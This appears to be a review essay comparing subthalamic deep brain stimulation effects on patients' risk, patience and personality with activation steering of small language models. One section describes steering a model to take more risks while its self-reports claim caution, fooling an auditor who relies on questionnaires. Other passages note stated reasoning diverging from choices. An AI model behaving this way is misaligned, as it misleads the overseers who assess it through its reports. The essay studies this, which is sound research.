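These results make a large immediate effect on patience unlikely. They are weaker evidence about changes that build up over months, since the patients had all been living with stimulation before the researchers switched it off for an hour or so. Amstutz, Petermann and colleagues (2025), in *Impulse Control Disorders and Effort‐Based Decision‐Making in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, followed ten patients from before surgery to about four months after it. The patients could win small sums by squeezing a handle, and decided each time whether the reward was worth the effort. They accepted 82.2 percent of the offers both before and after surgery. But when the researchers added 33 patients who had had stimulators for longer, they found that stimulation predicted faster decisions. The ten patients' average dose of medication had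 fallen by more than half between the two tests, so it is hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the lower dose.

### How much evidence is enough

If stimulation speeds up decisions but leaves most preferences alone, it may be changing how much evidence people want before they commit themselves. Psychologists describe this with the drift diffusion model. Evidence starts at zero and builds up over time. At each moment it moves towards the better option at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it back and forth. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches +a and the worse one if it reaches −a. The value a is the decision threshold. In this model, the chance of a wrong choice is

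1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

Suppose v = 0.5 and s = 1. With a threshold of 2, the exponent is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the person is wrong about 12 percent of the time. If the threshold drops to 0.5, the exponent falls to 0.5 and the error rate rises to about 38 percent, even though the person's values and the quality of the evidence haven't changed.

The lower threshold also makes decisions much faster. At the moment of choice, the evidence is +a if the decision is right and −a if it is wrong, so with an error rate of e it averages a(1 − 2e). The evidence grows at an average rate of v, so the average decision takes a(1 − 2e)/v, which is about 3 units of time with the higher threshold and a quarter of a unit with the lower one.

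A weaker drift can also increase errors. If the threshold stays at 2 but v falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the error rate is again 38 percent, yet the average decision now takes nearly 4 units, longer than before. Someone who barely prefers one option to the other therefore makes slower mistakes than someone who is hasty. By fitting the model to both choices and response times, researchers can estimate whether the threshold or the drift has changed. In decisions about money, the drift depends on how much more the person values one option than the other, so a change in priorities should appear in v, whereas the threshold a can change without any change in priorities.

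### Stimulation during hard decisions

The subthalamic nucleus helps hold back action, so it is a plausible place for the brain to adjust the threshold. On this account, it raises the threshold when a decision proves difficult, which gives the person more time. Frank and colleagues tested this in an early experiment, described in the 2013 review *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, using options that were rewarded with different probabilities. People normally slow down when the options are close, such as an 80 percent chance of reward against 70 percent. Patients with the stimulator off did this too, but with it on they answered close choices faster than easy ones. Later results were mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2020 review, covers four studies of such high-conflict decisions with 65 patients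 in total, and two found that stimulation made patients more impulsive.

Herz, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, looked at exactly when the current has this effect. Patients judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. In easy rounds, 50 percent of the dots moved the same way, and in hard rounds 8 percent did. Ten patients took part within a week of having their electrodes implanted, and seven completed the experiment. Without stimulation, they took about 0.7 seconds longer on the hard rounds and got 78 percent of them right, compared with 98 percent of the easy ones.

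In one session, the device switched the current on whenever the beta rhythm in the nucleus rose above its usual level, and off when it fell. Because the current came on at different moments in different rounds, the researchers could compare rounds with and without stimulation at each tenth of a second. Stimulation reduced the normal slowing on hard rounds only if it came 400 to 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. The researchers also marked the moments in the unstimulated session when the device would have switched on. They found no such effect there, so the rhythm itself was not responsible.

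When they fitted the drift diffusion model, the threshold was higher on hard rounds than on easy ones, as expected, but this difference disappeared when stimulation fell within that tenth of a second. They found no change in the drift. Nearly all answers on hard rounds came later than 500 milliseconds, yet later stimulation had no effect on speed. This suggests that the current interferes with setting the threshold rather than simply releasing a brake at the moment of action.

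Across both kinds of stimulation, the current reduced the slowing on hard rounds by an average of only 7 percent, and the patients did not make significantly more errors. The example above, in which the threshold falls to a quarter of its value, shows how the model works but greatly exaggerates the current's effect in this experiment.

Stimulation does not always change the threshold. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) had 13 patients guess whether a cartoon mouse would run left or right. Patients saw a series of pictures of the mouse, each with a 70 percent chance of facing the way it would run, and could answer at any time. The evidence could be counted as one direction's lead over the other, so after left, right, left, left, the lead for "left" was two. Many people accept a smaller lead as time passes,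 and the researchers wanted to know whether stimulation changes how quickly this threshold falls.

Leimbach and colleagues found no sign that stimulation affects this decline. The data were about four times as likely if stimulation has no effect on it as if it has one (a Bayes factor of 4.26). Speed and accuracy were also the same with the stimulator on and off. The researchers point out that the task had no time pressure or reward, and that each picture favoured only one answer, so there was little conflict. They also tested patients with the stimulator on and off on the same day, so tiredness or lingering effects of the current may have hidden a difference.

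Hendriks and colleagues likewise found that stimulation did not change how many coloured beads patients drew before deciding which of two jars the beads came from. Patients could also take their time over this task, so the two null results support the view that stimulation mainly affects decisions that are both quick and difficult.

### Hastier under conflict, more cautious about bets

A lower threshold can explain why patients rush a difficult choice, but it can't by itself explain why they bet less. When a patient holds a 6 and leans neither way, the drift is zero and the formula gives a 50 percent chance of a high stake, whatever the threshold. If the patient leans one way, a lower threshold brings the choices closer to 50–50. But Patel and colleagues' patients started near 50 percent on average and moved away from it.

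Patel and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how long the stimulation lasts. Earlier research indicated that a short burst makes cells in the nucleus fire more, while prolonged stimulation silences them. The team had also recorded 27 cells in six other patients during surgery. When those patients held a 6, the cells were slightly more active before a low stake than before a high one. One second of current might therefore strengthen a natural signal for caution, whereas continuous treatment would weaken it. But the bursts in the moving-dots experiment made patients hastier. In the card game, patients who staked $20 after a burst did so faster than those who staked $5. Patel and colleagues read this as a failure to slow down when betting against their own inclination, so the same second of current seems to have made patients hastier as well as more cautious.

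Haste might also make patients more cautious if the cautious option is easier. Voon and colleagues point out that the outcome of declining a bet is certain and that declining takes less thought, so a patient in a hurry might choose to decline. In their review, Herz and colleagues suggest that people who decide quickly fall back on habit, and that people with Parkinson's disease are habitually averse to risk.

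The model can represent such a habit as a starting point slightly closer to the low stake. Suppose the drift is zero and the evidence begins at −0.2. The chance of reaching the high stake is then (a − 0.2)/(2a), where a is the threshold. This chance is 45 percent with a threshold of 2 and 30 percent with a threshold of 0.5. The same slight leaning affects choices more when people decide in a hurry, so a lower threshold alone could produce both effects.

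The timing of the choices counts against this explanation. A head start towards the low stake should make low-stake choices faster, but under stimulation the high-stake choices were faster. Stimulation also did not speed up patients' bets overall. When Voon and colleagues fitted the model to the Shanghai data, they found no change in the threshold but some evidence that the drift moved towards declining the bet. One analysis gave P = 0.103 for this change, while another favoured it by about ten to one. If the drift does change, stimulation affects how attractive a bet seems, not just how long people think about it.

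### Does stimulation change priorities?

Stimulation can change a patient's disposition to hurry, but the experiments on difficult choices do not show that it changes the patient's priorities. A patient who hurriedly picks a 70 percent chance over an 80 percent chance may still prefer the better odds, and would probably choose them if made to wait. The results on waiting and effort are also evidence against a change in priorities, because patients in those experiments had no reason to hurry and their choices stayed nearly the same.

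Of the findings from these experiments, reduced betting is the best evidence that stimulation changes what patients want. It appeared in two hospitals, and in the Shanghai analysis, the change was in the part of the model that reflects how attractive a bet seems. However, fewer than 30 people received stimulation across the two experiments, for one second at a time, and in the second experiment it may have made one button easier to press. Seinstra and colleagues also gave their patients a set of lotteries and found no overall effect of stimulation on risk taking, although many patients answered inconsistently.

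In a study by Seymour and colleagues, patients chose repeatedly among four pictures, each of which could win or lose them a euro, with odds that slowly changed. They earned €7.82 on average with stimulation and €15.50 without it. After a loss, they chose the same picture again 49 percent of the time with stimulation and 37 percent without. Stimulation reduced the influence of both wins and losses on later choices, though the balance between the two did not clearly change. Neither haste nor new priorities neatly explains this pattern. The results may have mattered less to the patients, or the patients may have chosen before fully taking the results into account. Seymour and colleagues consider the second explanation possible, which would again point to a change in the decision threshold.

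The effects of medication are easily mistaken for those of stimulation. Up to a quarter of medicated patients develop an impulse control disorder such as pathological gambling or compulsive shopping. According to Herz and colleagues' review, drugs that act on the dopamine system can make patients give more weight to possible gains and less to possible downsides, whereas stimulation shortens deliberation. These disorders usually improve after surgery, probably because patients then need less medication. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 review, adds that some patients develop new addictive behaviours after the operation, likely because an electrode is in the wrong place or the dose has not been reduced enough. If a patient stops gambling after surgery, their priorities may well have changed, but the smaller dose is a likelier cause than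 the stimulation.

A high number of risky choices by a patient or a steered language model is weak evidence of changed priorities unless we also know whether the preference for risk survives slow, careful deliberation. There is stronger evidence that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus shortens deliberation over hard choices than that it changes what people want.

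## Risk, patience and generosity in steered language models

The experiments on stimulated patients relied on people's choices, such as how often they bet $20. With a language model, a researcher can measure both choices and self-reports under the same intervention, by adding the same vector while the model plays a game and while it answers a questionnaire. If the two changed together, a developer could learn how a model tends to act by asking it, which takes much less work than testing its behavior.

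Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tried this with four models that anyone can download and alter: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Earlier researchers had found that models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behaviour. But those researchers had only compared answers to different prompts, so the mismatch could have come from the prompts rather than from anything inside the model.

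### Two games and two questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down, and the player knows how many of them are loss cards. Each good card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money earned from it. The researchers used versions of both games in which the player decides in advance how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump.

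They did not collect written answers. They read off the probability that the model gave to each possible number and calculated

log [P(more than half the maximum) / P(half or less)]

A model with a 20 percent chance of turning over more than 16 cards scores log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and one with a 50 percent chance scores zero.

One questionnaire is a 44-item personality inventory with no items about risk. The researchers scored it by how closely the answers fit the profile of people who take more risks. These people tend to be more open and outgoing, and less anxious, less agreeable and less conscientious. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, lists 30 risky activities, and the respondent rates how likely they are to do each one.

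The team built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- Task instructions: the researchers contrasted orders to take or avoid risks in one particular game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible".
- The model's own choices: they showed the model many versions of a game, ranked these by how many cards or pumps it was inclined to choose, and contrasted the high half with the low half. These vectors involve no text about being bold or cautious.
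- Descriptions of risk-takers: they contrasted, for example, someone who goes skydiving without hesitation with someone who avoids dangerous sports.
- Personality profiles: they contrasted the traits that go with risk-taking with their opposites, again without mentioning risk.

They added each vector to the middle layers of the model in one run and subtracted it in another, then took the difference between the two scores. To judge the size of this difference, they did the same with eight random vectors in each model and used the standard deviation of those differences as the unit. They counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 units in the intended direction. They also repeated everything under 20 conditions, for example after telling the model that it was a makeup artist or a web developer, so that no result would depend on one wording.

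### What each kind of vector changed

These are the median shifts, in units of the random-direction control:

| Source of the vector | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Five of the nine methods built the steering vector from descriptions or personality profiles. With four models and two games, these vectors changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game, but they changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

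The unit is small because random vectors hardly changed the answers, so a shift of 42 units is smaller than it sounds. One of the card-game vectors moved the score by 0.85 between backward and forward steering, which multiplies the odds by e^0.85, or about 2.3. A model with a 20 percent chance of turning over more than half the deck when steered towards caution would have about a 37 percent chance when steered towards risk. Another vector, calculated differently and from the model's choices in a separate set of card games, moved the score by 1.77, which would raise a 20 percent chance to 59 percent.

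Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength of the trait vectors up to eightfold, in case they had been too weak to affect the games. On average, the vectors' effect on behaviour stayed within the range of random vectors at every strength. A few combinations crossed the threshold, but not consistently. Qwen became more cautious in the card game under some vectors meant to make it bolder, while several models pumped the balloon more at high strength.

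The team also gave the models the same descriptions as written instructions. At the standard strength, the text had about 11 times as much effect as the vector. Trait descriptions still mostly affected the questionnaires, and only about 15 percent of their combined shift appeared in the games, compared with about 51 percent for task instructions. Describing a model as a bold person therefore changes its self-description far more than its play, whether the description is given as text or as a vector.

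### A larger number or a bolder choice

The vectors that worked best in the games had a narrow effect. Those built from choices in one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other. One balloon vector moved the balloon score by 1.63 but the card score by only 0.03.

The vector built from the card games may have had almost no effect on the balloon task because of how the researchers built it. The card games differed in the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, so the games in which a model would turn over many cards were probably those in which doing so was a good bet. The vector could therefore make a game seem more favourable without making the model bolder.

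Vectors from task instructions were an apparent exception, because they changed results on both the games and the questionnaires, but most of their effect on behaviour depended on superficial cues. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve further directions for such cues, including large quantities and the format of the answers, and removed them from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, and the remainder did not clear the threshold at any strength. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues, and vectors for quantity alone changed behaviour in both games more than the instruction vectors did. After the same removal, the own-choice vectors kept 74 percent of their effect.

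It's hard to say how much of this effect came from the vector simply favoring larger numbers. In both games, taking more risk means naming a larger number, so removing "larger number" from the vector also removes part of its intended effect. A game in which the bolder answer is a smaller number would separate boldness from quantity. For instance, the model could choose how many cards to leave face down. A vector for boldness should then lower the answer, while a vector for quantity should raise it.

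### Claiming caution while taking risks

The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. Removing from a vector whatever it shared with the other set left between 92 and 102 percent of its effect. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tried mixing the two. They took a direction b that changed behaviour and a direction s that changed self-report, both of length one, and calculated

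(1 − w)b + ws or (1 − w)b − ws

where w is the share given to self-report. They then rescaled the result to length one. With a plus sign, the mixture should make the model play more boldly and describe itself as bolder. With a minus sign, it should play more boldly and describe itself as more cautious.

Suppose b and s are at right angles and w is 0.5. The mixture with a minus sign is 0.5b − 0.5s, which becomes about 0.71b − 0.71s after rescaling. It keeps 71 percent of the push towards bold play and adds an equal push towards a cautious self-description. If b and s were the same direction, the mixture would be (1 − 2w)b, which pushes play and self-description the same way or, at w = 0.5, does nothing.

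The experiment easily separated the models' behaviour from their self-reports. With a plus sign, the two moved in the same direction in 91 percent of cases. Changing the sign to a minus raised the share of cases in which they moved in opposite directions from 8.5 percent to 77 percent, ranging from 69 percent in OLMo to 89 percent in Qwen. Making a model act boldly and claim caution was about as easy as making it act cautiously and claim boldness.

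These figures count only the direction of each change, however small. Without steering, the two disagreed about 40 percent of the time as the researchers varied the model's assigned role, which is close to chance. The figures also exclude the DOSPERT results for Qwen and OLMo, where the self-report vectors had not pushed the answers towards risk. Including those results lowers the 77 percent to about 71. Giving self-report a larger share of the mixture made contradictions more common but weakened the effect on play. As w rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the shift in the card game fell from about 42 units to 9.

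Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it take more risks while its questionnaire answers became more cautious. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the model had become more cautious. People's self-descriptions are not a very good guide to their risk-taking either. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their choices in risk games agreed only weakly with those answers and with their choices in other games.

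All four models are small by current standards, and each made single decisions instead of working through a long task. The balloon results also need some caution because the models rarely begin an answer to that prompt with a bare number, which means the scores are based on only about 4 percent of the total probability. The same pattern appears in the card game, which does not have this problem.

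Training may link self-report and behaviour more closely than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier research in which models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, without being trained to do so.

### From $15 to $55 in the Dictator Game

Vectors built from traits do sometimes change what a model does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) worked with Qwen 2.5-7B, which is the same family and size as one of the four models above. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects like charitable giving and helping co-workers, once with instructions to be altruistic and once with instructions to put itself first. They contrasted the activations for the two sets of answers to get an altruism vector, which they added at layer 20.

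In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a strength of 3. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared about once per answer at that strength and almost never without steering. At a strength of −3, the model wrote "utility" 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

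The altruism vector also raised offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing. This is weaker evidence of altruism, because a selfish player would also offer enough to avoid rejection. The steered model also cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the vector's effect was not limited to larger gifts.

Steering in the opposite direction made the model slightly more self-interested down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. The offers had little room to fall, since the unsteered model gave away only $15 and its answers were about as altruistic as those it wrote under selfish instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, in which case reducing altruism would not make the model more selfish.

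Strong steering in either direction also made the answers less coherent, and the stated reasoning sometimes did not match the final choice. A model disrupted in this way might default to a middling sum like $50, which would look like generosity. Sun and Zhang compared steered answers with unsteered ones but not with answers steered by random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the rise to $55 came from this disruption. The change in vocabulary suggests that disruption does not explain the whole rise.

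The model's language often changed more than its decisions. In the Apology Game, the model chooses how much to compensate another player for a $100 loss it caused earlier. As the steering strength increased from 0 to 5, another model's altruism ratings of the answers tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness in the same way and tested it in a Trust Game, in which any money the model sends to its partner triples and the partner decides how much to return. The partner had previously kept everything. As the steering strength increased, the model's answers were rated as more forgiving, but it sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and recommended sending a small sum, around $30, as a measured sign of trust. Without steering, the model was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and consider how much it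 stood to gain. Someone who read only the explanations would have thought that steering had made the model more forgiving, even though it was trusting the partner with less money.

### The odds of waiting

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, steered the patience of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They collected pairs of answers to the same question, one aimed at an immediate benefit and the other at a long-term one. They built the steering vector from pairs that avoided words about time, so that it wouldn't just pick up those words. A simple classifier trained on the activations at layer 26 could tell the two kinds of answer apart 99 percent of the time, and they used the direction it relied on as the steering vector.

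The main test takes the log probability the model gives to a long-term answer and subtracts that of a short-term one. The average difference was 0.17 without steering and 1.39 with the vector added at layer 22 and a strength of 50. The increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term answer by e^1.22, or about 3.4. If only those two answers were possible, the chance of the long-term answer on a question with the average difference would rise from 54 to 80 percent. The strength could not be raised much further, because the output became incoherent at 60.

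Layer 26 was the best place to read the model's orientation, but steering worked poorly there. At a strength of 20, it raised the score to 0.40, compared with 0.68 at layer 22. The layer with the clearest signal is not necessarily the best one to steer, because few layers remain after it in which a change could affect the answer.

The researchers also had the steered model respond to 13 open-ended prompts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the responses from −10 for short-term thinking to 10 for long-term thinking. At the same layer and strength, steering towards the long term raised the average score by 2.2 points, and steering towards the short term lowered it by 4. In response to a prompt about how a team should handle a major organisational challenge, the model steered towards the long term wrote about resilience and shared purpose, while the model steered towards the short term stressed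 immediate communication and knowing the deadline. No human ratings confirmed these scores, and giving long-term advice is closer to self-description than to making an actual sacrifice.

It is also doubtful that this model had a stable preference for steering to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it choices between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. With no deadline, it chose the larger sum 96 percent of the time. When they added deadlines of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, it still chose the larger sum about half the time. It mostly picked whichever option came first, and swapping the order changed its answer at least 94 percent of the time. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed this test almost perfectly.

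A related model, Qwen3-4B, gave conflicting signs of patience. On a standard set of 27 choices about money, it seemed several times more patient than people. But when it had to explain its reasoning, it chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week. A vector that makes patient answers more likely in models like these may change how they tend to complete sentences without giving them a lasting concern for the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their own evidence for steering "suggestive".

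### Safer investments with the same financial knowledge

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues tested a model's preference and its related knowledge together. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind Golden Gate Claude, to find features in Gemma-2-9B-IT, including one labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts". They turned this feature up while the model chose between a fund tracking the S&P 500, with higher risk and potentially higher returns, and US Treasury bonds, with low risk and low returns.

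The probability of choosing the bonds rose smoothly with the strength of steering. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the model written instructions to be 10, 20 or 30 percent more risk-averse, its choices changed less predictably, in sudden jumps. They saw similar jumps with GPT-5.5, so the size of the model was not the only cause.

They then gave it two questions on which an investor's attitude to risk should make no difference. One was a choice between two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million. The other was whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates go up (they fall). The steered model answered both correctly at every steering strength. Written instructions about risk could make the model choose the less valuable project or give the wrong answer about bonds.

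Chen and colleagues argue that an instruction to be risk-averse disturbs unrelated concepts. The instruction changed the activity of features for other topics, such as how closely an investment follows the market, and the largest of these changes was about half the size of the change in risk aversion. Some of these changes are to be expected, since a cautious investor has good reason to think about how far a fund might fall, but that concern would not justify choosing a project that is worth less and no safer.

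Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to changing what a model prefers without changing what it knows. But two multiple-choice questions test very little financial knowledge. The prompt also described the bonds as "low risk", so a general push towards caution could have drawn the model directly to those words. The questions about projects and bond prices had no cautious-sounding answer, which may be why steering didn't change the model's answers to them.

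Chen and colleagues also tested, without steering, whether the model could explain its own forecasts. They had it read news articles, predict whether each would raise or lower economic measures such as employment or bond rates, and then rate how much weight it had given to each of 46 topics. To compare these ratings with the model's internal processing, they multiplied each feature's activation by the forecast's sensitivity to that feature. The ratings matched the internal results for many of the forecasts, but for four of the economic measures the match was too weak to distinguish from chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the internal method, which is an approximation. Still, the model's account of its reasons was only a partial guide even without steering.

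### Why traits changed generosity but not card games

The altruism vector more than tripled what Qwen gave away, but vectors for risk-taking left its play in the card game at chance. One of the risk methods was close to Sun and Zhang's, since it too averaged the activations from answers the model had written in character. The difference might come from steering strength. Kocielnik and colleagues did not try that risk method at higher strengths, although the other trait vectors they strengthened still did not reliably change play.

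The kind of answer the model had to give may matter more. Sun and Zhang's model explained its decision in writing, so steering could change its reasons and, if it wrote them first, those reasons could influence the sum it chose. The investment and patience experiments offered options in words, some of which matched the trait. In the card and balloon games, the model had to produce a number at once, with no text in which to express boldness. A trait vector might mainly make certain words and ideas more likely, and affect a decision only when the model uses them to make it.

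Researchers could test this by letting a steered model write out its reasoning before it gives the number of cards to turn over. If it then took more risk, the trait vector would have affected its behaviour through the text it wrote. Another useful test is a game in which the trait should lead the model to choose a smaller amount. Sun and Zhang included one, in which two players fish from a shared lake and altruism means taking fewer fish, but they report actual amounts only for the games involving dollars.

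The same explanation would account for why self-report is so easy to change. A questionnaire item about skydiving, for example, has much in common with a description of a thrill-seeker, even when the wording differs, so a vector built from the description can easily affect the answer. A lasting concern would have to influence choices that do not resemble the text used to build the vector. The altruism vector did this to some extent, since it came from moral dilemmas and changed how the model played economic games. The card-game and balloon vectors did not. Their effects were narrow, like those of subthalamic stimulation, which made patients more cautious about bets but no less willing to wait for money.

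## Changes to a whole character in patients and in models

The experiments on risk and patience measured one or two tendencies at a time, usually in a single short session. But patients live with stimulation for years, and a developer might steer a model for as long as people use it. A small intervention could have wider effects over that time, or in situations that a card game doesn't test. A person's character is all of their dispositions, so to find out whether it has changed, researchers have to measure many dispositions at once, including some that nobody was trying to alter.

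### Forethought and persistence after surgery

Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, followed 40 patients in Oslo with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. The patients answered three personality questionnaires before surgery and again after three months of stimulation, and some close relatives answered one of the questionnaires about the patient. The relatives reported that patients now thought less about consequences before acting (P = 0.027). The patients' own answers to the same questions did not change significantly, but on other questions the patients rated themselves as less persistent when frustrated (P = 0.006) and lower on a scale for spirituality and self-forgetfulness (P = 0.024).

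The finding on forethought is based on only 17 relatives, because the others did not answer both times. Pham and colleagues also tested 17 scores without correcting for the number of tests, so about one would fall below P = 0.05 by chance. Three did, but none would pass the strictest common correction, which requires P below about 0.003. The other scores, including those for novelty seeking, cooperativeness and neuroticism, did not change significantly. If stimulation had transformed these patients' characters, more of the scores should have changed.

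The Oslo team repeated the questionnaires a year after surgery. Pham, Skogseid and colleagues (2021), in *Impulsivity in Parkinson’s disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, report that average persistence had fallen from 2.4 to 1.8 in 47 patients, a medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.5). Their persistence was already low before surgery, since a healthy Italian sample averaged 3.1. None of the other six traits on that questionnaire changed significantly. Relatives still tended to report less forethought, but the change was no longer significant (P = 0.09). The early change may have been temporary, or the families may have got used to it. The two studies probably share many patients, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

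### The characteristics patients most feared losing

A standard questionnaire may miss what matters most to a particular person. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) therefore asked each patient at the Cleveland Clinic, before surgery, to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The most common choices concerned positive emotion, such as humour, optimism and friendliness. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, then rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and again six and twelve months after it.

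Among the 49 pairs who finished the study, both the patients' and the partners' average ratings rose over the year. At six months, 23 patients reported a marked increase (one standard deviation or more) in at least one characteristic, four reported a marked decrease, and the other 22 reported neither. The partners' ratings gave nearly the same totals. These changes were unrelated to how much the patients' movement had improved.

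Some of the increase may be a return to an earlier self, since the average ratings moved closer to how patients remembered themselves in the past. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review, describes an Australian interview study with a similar finding. For some of the 11 patients, stimulation helped restore the person they had been before the illness, and the changes that came with worsening disease affected caregivers most.

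Merner and colleagues designed their study to detect the loss of something valued, so it could miss other changes. If a patient feared losing their sense of humour and kept it, but became careless with money, the ratings would show no harm. The study also had no comparison group, and everyone giving a rating knew about the surgery and probably hoped it had been worthwhile.

Group averages can also hide large changes in individuals. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* followed 55 patients for six months. Impulsive and compulsive behaviour worsened in 27.3 percent and improved in 29.1 percent, so more than half changed noticeably, even though the two groups nearly cancel out in an average.

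### Stimulation, medication, disease or relief

Writers on the ethics of brain stimulation often assume that it changes personality. *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2021) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found very few first-hand studies to support this. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that most studies reported no change in traits or mixed results. Evidence that patients made progress in work, social life and leisure was somewhat more consistent. Only one of the studies it reviewed was a randomised trial.

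A change in a patient's character has at least four possible causes: the current, the smaller dose of medication that usually follows surgery, the progress of the disease, and the relief of symptoms. In the three-month Oslo study, the average dose fell by about half. Pham and colleagues suspect the current because dopamine drugs tend to make people more impulsive, so a lower dose should have made patients less impulsive. In the one-year study, the fall in persistence did not correlate significantly with either the reduction in dose or the improvement in movement.

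The largest randomised comparison found the opposite for impulsiveness. In *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone*, Lhommee, Wojtecki and Czernecki (2018) report on a trial that assigned 251 patients to medication alone or to medication plus stimulation. After two years, the score for behaviours linked to too much dopamine had fallen by 1.26 points in the stimulated group and risen by 1.12 points in the other. The stimulated patients had cut their medication by 39 percent, while the others had increased theirs by 21 percent. The treatment as a whole therefore reduced these behaviours, but the trial can't show what stimulation would have done at an unchanged dose of medication. Patients and doctors also knew who had had surgery.

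Comparing stimulated patients with patients who had no electrodes gives some idea of how the disease and its drugs can affect personality. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients with brain stimulation and 15 with pumps that deliver levodopa into the gut to recall how their personality had changed. A relative of each patient answered the same questions. In both groups, most patients reported becoming less conscientious and more neurotic. Twelve of the 17 stimulated patients also reported becoming less outgoing, while the pump patients tended to feel more adventurous. Eight of the stimulated patients thought they had become more agreeable, but their relatives' answers differed significantly, and some relatives reported the opposite.

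The pump patients never received current, so it is unlikely to have caused the changes that both groups share. But the answers depend on memory, and the typical stimulated patient looked back over four years, compared with six months for the typical pump patient. The scoring also exaggerates how common change was. A trait counted as changed unless the increases and decreases across its eight to ten items cancelled out exactly, so a change in a single item could be enough.

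Of the possible causes of a personality change, symptom relief is the hardest to separate from the current. Switching the stimulator off often doesn't separate them, because the new trait and the relief may disappear together, as with Mr. B.'s taste for Johnny Cash. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) explain that researchers would need a control group whose symptoms had improved just as much without stimulation, but patients usually have the operation because nothing else has worked. Pugh and colleagues add that a change of personality matters to the patient whether the current or the relief caused it.

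Moving the current can help to identify the cause of apathy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus in Parkinson's Disease*, combined nine studies and found that apathy scores rose by 0.35 standard deviations after surgery. One explanation is that patients take a lower dose of dopamine drugs after the operation. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* describes a study in which 34 of 63 patients became apathetic within months, which the researchers attributed to rapid withdrawal of these drugs. Yet *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which the rise in apathy did not depend on reducing the medication. In the large randomised trial, apathy changed about equally with and without stimulation.

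*A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study*, the plan for a new trial, mentions three patients whose severe apathy disappeared when clinicians moved the current to a higher contact on the same electrode. A change in dose or the progress of the disease would not easily explain their recovery. Three cases are too few to show how often the current is responsible, so the trial will move the current in 26 apathetic patients and compare the results with those under their usual settings.

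### From a description of a trait to a persona vector

With a model, researchers can change one trait and measure the others directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a standard way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, hallucination (making things up) or "evil", which here means actively trying to harm or manipulate people.

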